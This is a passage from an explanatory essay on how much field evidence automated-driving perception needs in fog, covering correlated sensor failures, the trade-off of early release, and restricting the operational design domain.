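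Werling and colleagues assume independence only for this first analysis, and fog is a good reason to question that assumption because it weakens both camera and lidar. If 0.5% of encounters take place in fog, the 1,000 encounters include about five such cases. Suppose the camera and lidar miss the same 5% of pedestrians in fog. This alone causes 25 misses in 100,000 encounters, more than twenty times the calculated rate. Five foggy encounters would include no such miss about three times in four. The developer could use augmentation to look for these joint failures, as long as it adds the same fog to both sensors' data, but only field data can show how often they happen.

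### The cost of waiting for field evidence

Waiting for complete field evidence also reduces safety if the system would have prevented accidents in the meantime. Kalra and Groves made a related argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, the earlier introduction saved more lives.

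However, their comparison assumes that the cars are 10% safer. The developer in the fog example doesn't know whether its car is safer or more dangerous than a human driver, and it can't find out from artificial fog. Kalra and Groves's good argument against demanding perfection is therefore weaker as an argument for accepting poor evidence.

The case for an early release is stronger for an emergency brake that assists a human driver. Suppose such a brake would prevent 30 collisions with pedestrians in fog each year. If three more years of testing delayed its release, 90 collisions would happen that the brake would have prevented. If the brake misses a pedestrian, the driver can still react and is often no worse off than without it, unless they have come to rely on the system.

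In the hazard analysis for SMIRK, the team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, but saw almost no chance for the driver to counteract needless braking after a false detection. An early release therefore needs particularly good evidence on false detections. Tests on the generated drone images overestimated false detections several times over, while tests on the nearly empty scenes used for SMIRK could easily underestimate them.

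A car that drives itself has no attentive driver to notice an object its perception system misses, but its developer can release it first for easier conditions. BMW's first Level 3 system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Similarly, a developer without enough evidence for fog can exclude fog from the operational design domain, so that people still benefit from the car in clear weather.

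The car then has to recognise fog and hand over to the driver or stop safely. In SMIRK, an early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise in recognising nightfall and heavy fog. It wasn't sensitive enough to small objects, so the team restricted it to the area around each detected object. The final version may therefore reject a cone, but it doesn't reliably detect fog.

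Excluding fog can reduce the amount of field data needed, but it doesn't remove the need. Suppose the model misses 2% of pedestrians in fog, and the car fails to recognise fog in 0.5% of foggy encounters. If the two failures are independent, the car drives on and misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in fog. Supporting the 2% figure takes roughly 150 real encounters in fog without a miss, and supporting the 0.5% figure takes roughly 600 separate foggy situations, all recognised. The developer would still have to check that the failures are independent, because fog that the car doesn't recognise may also hide pedestrians in unusual ways.
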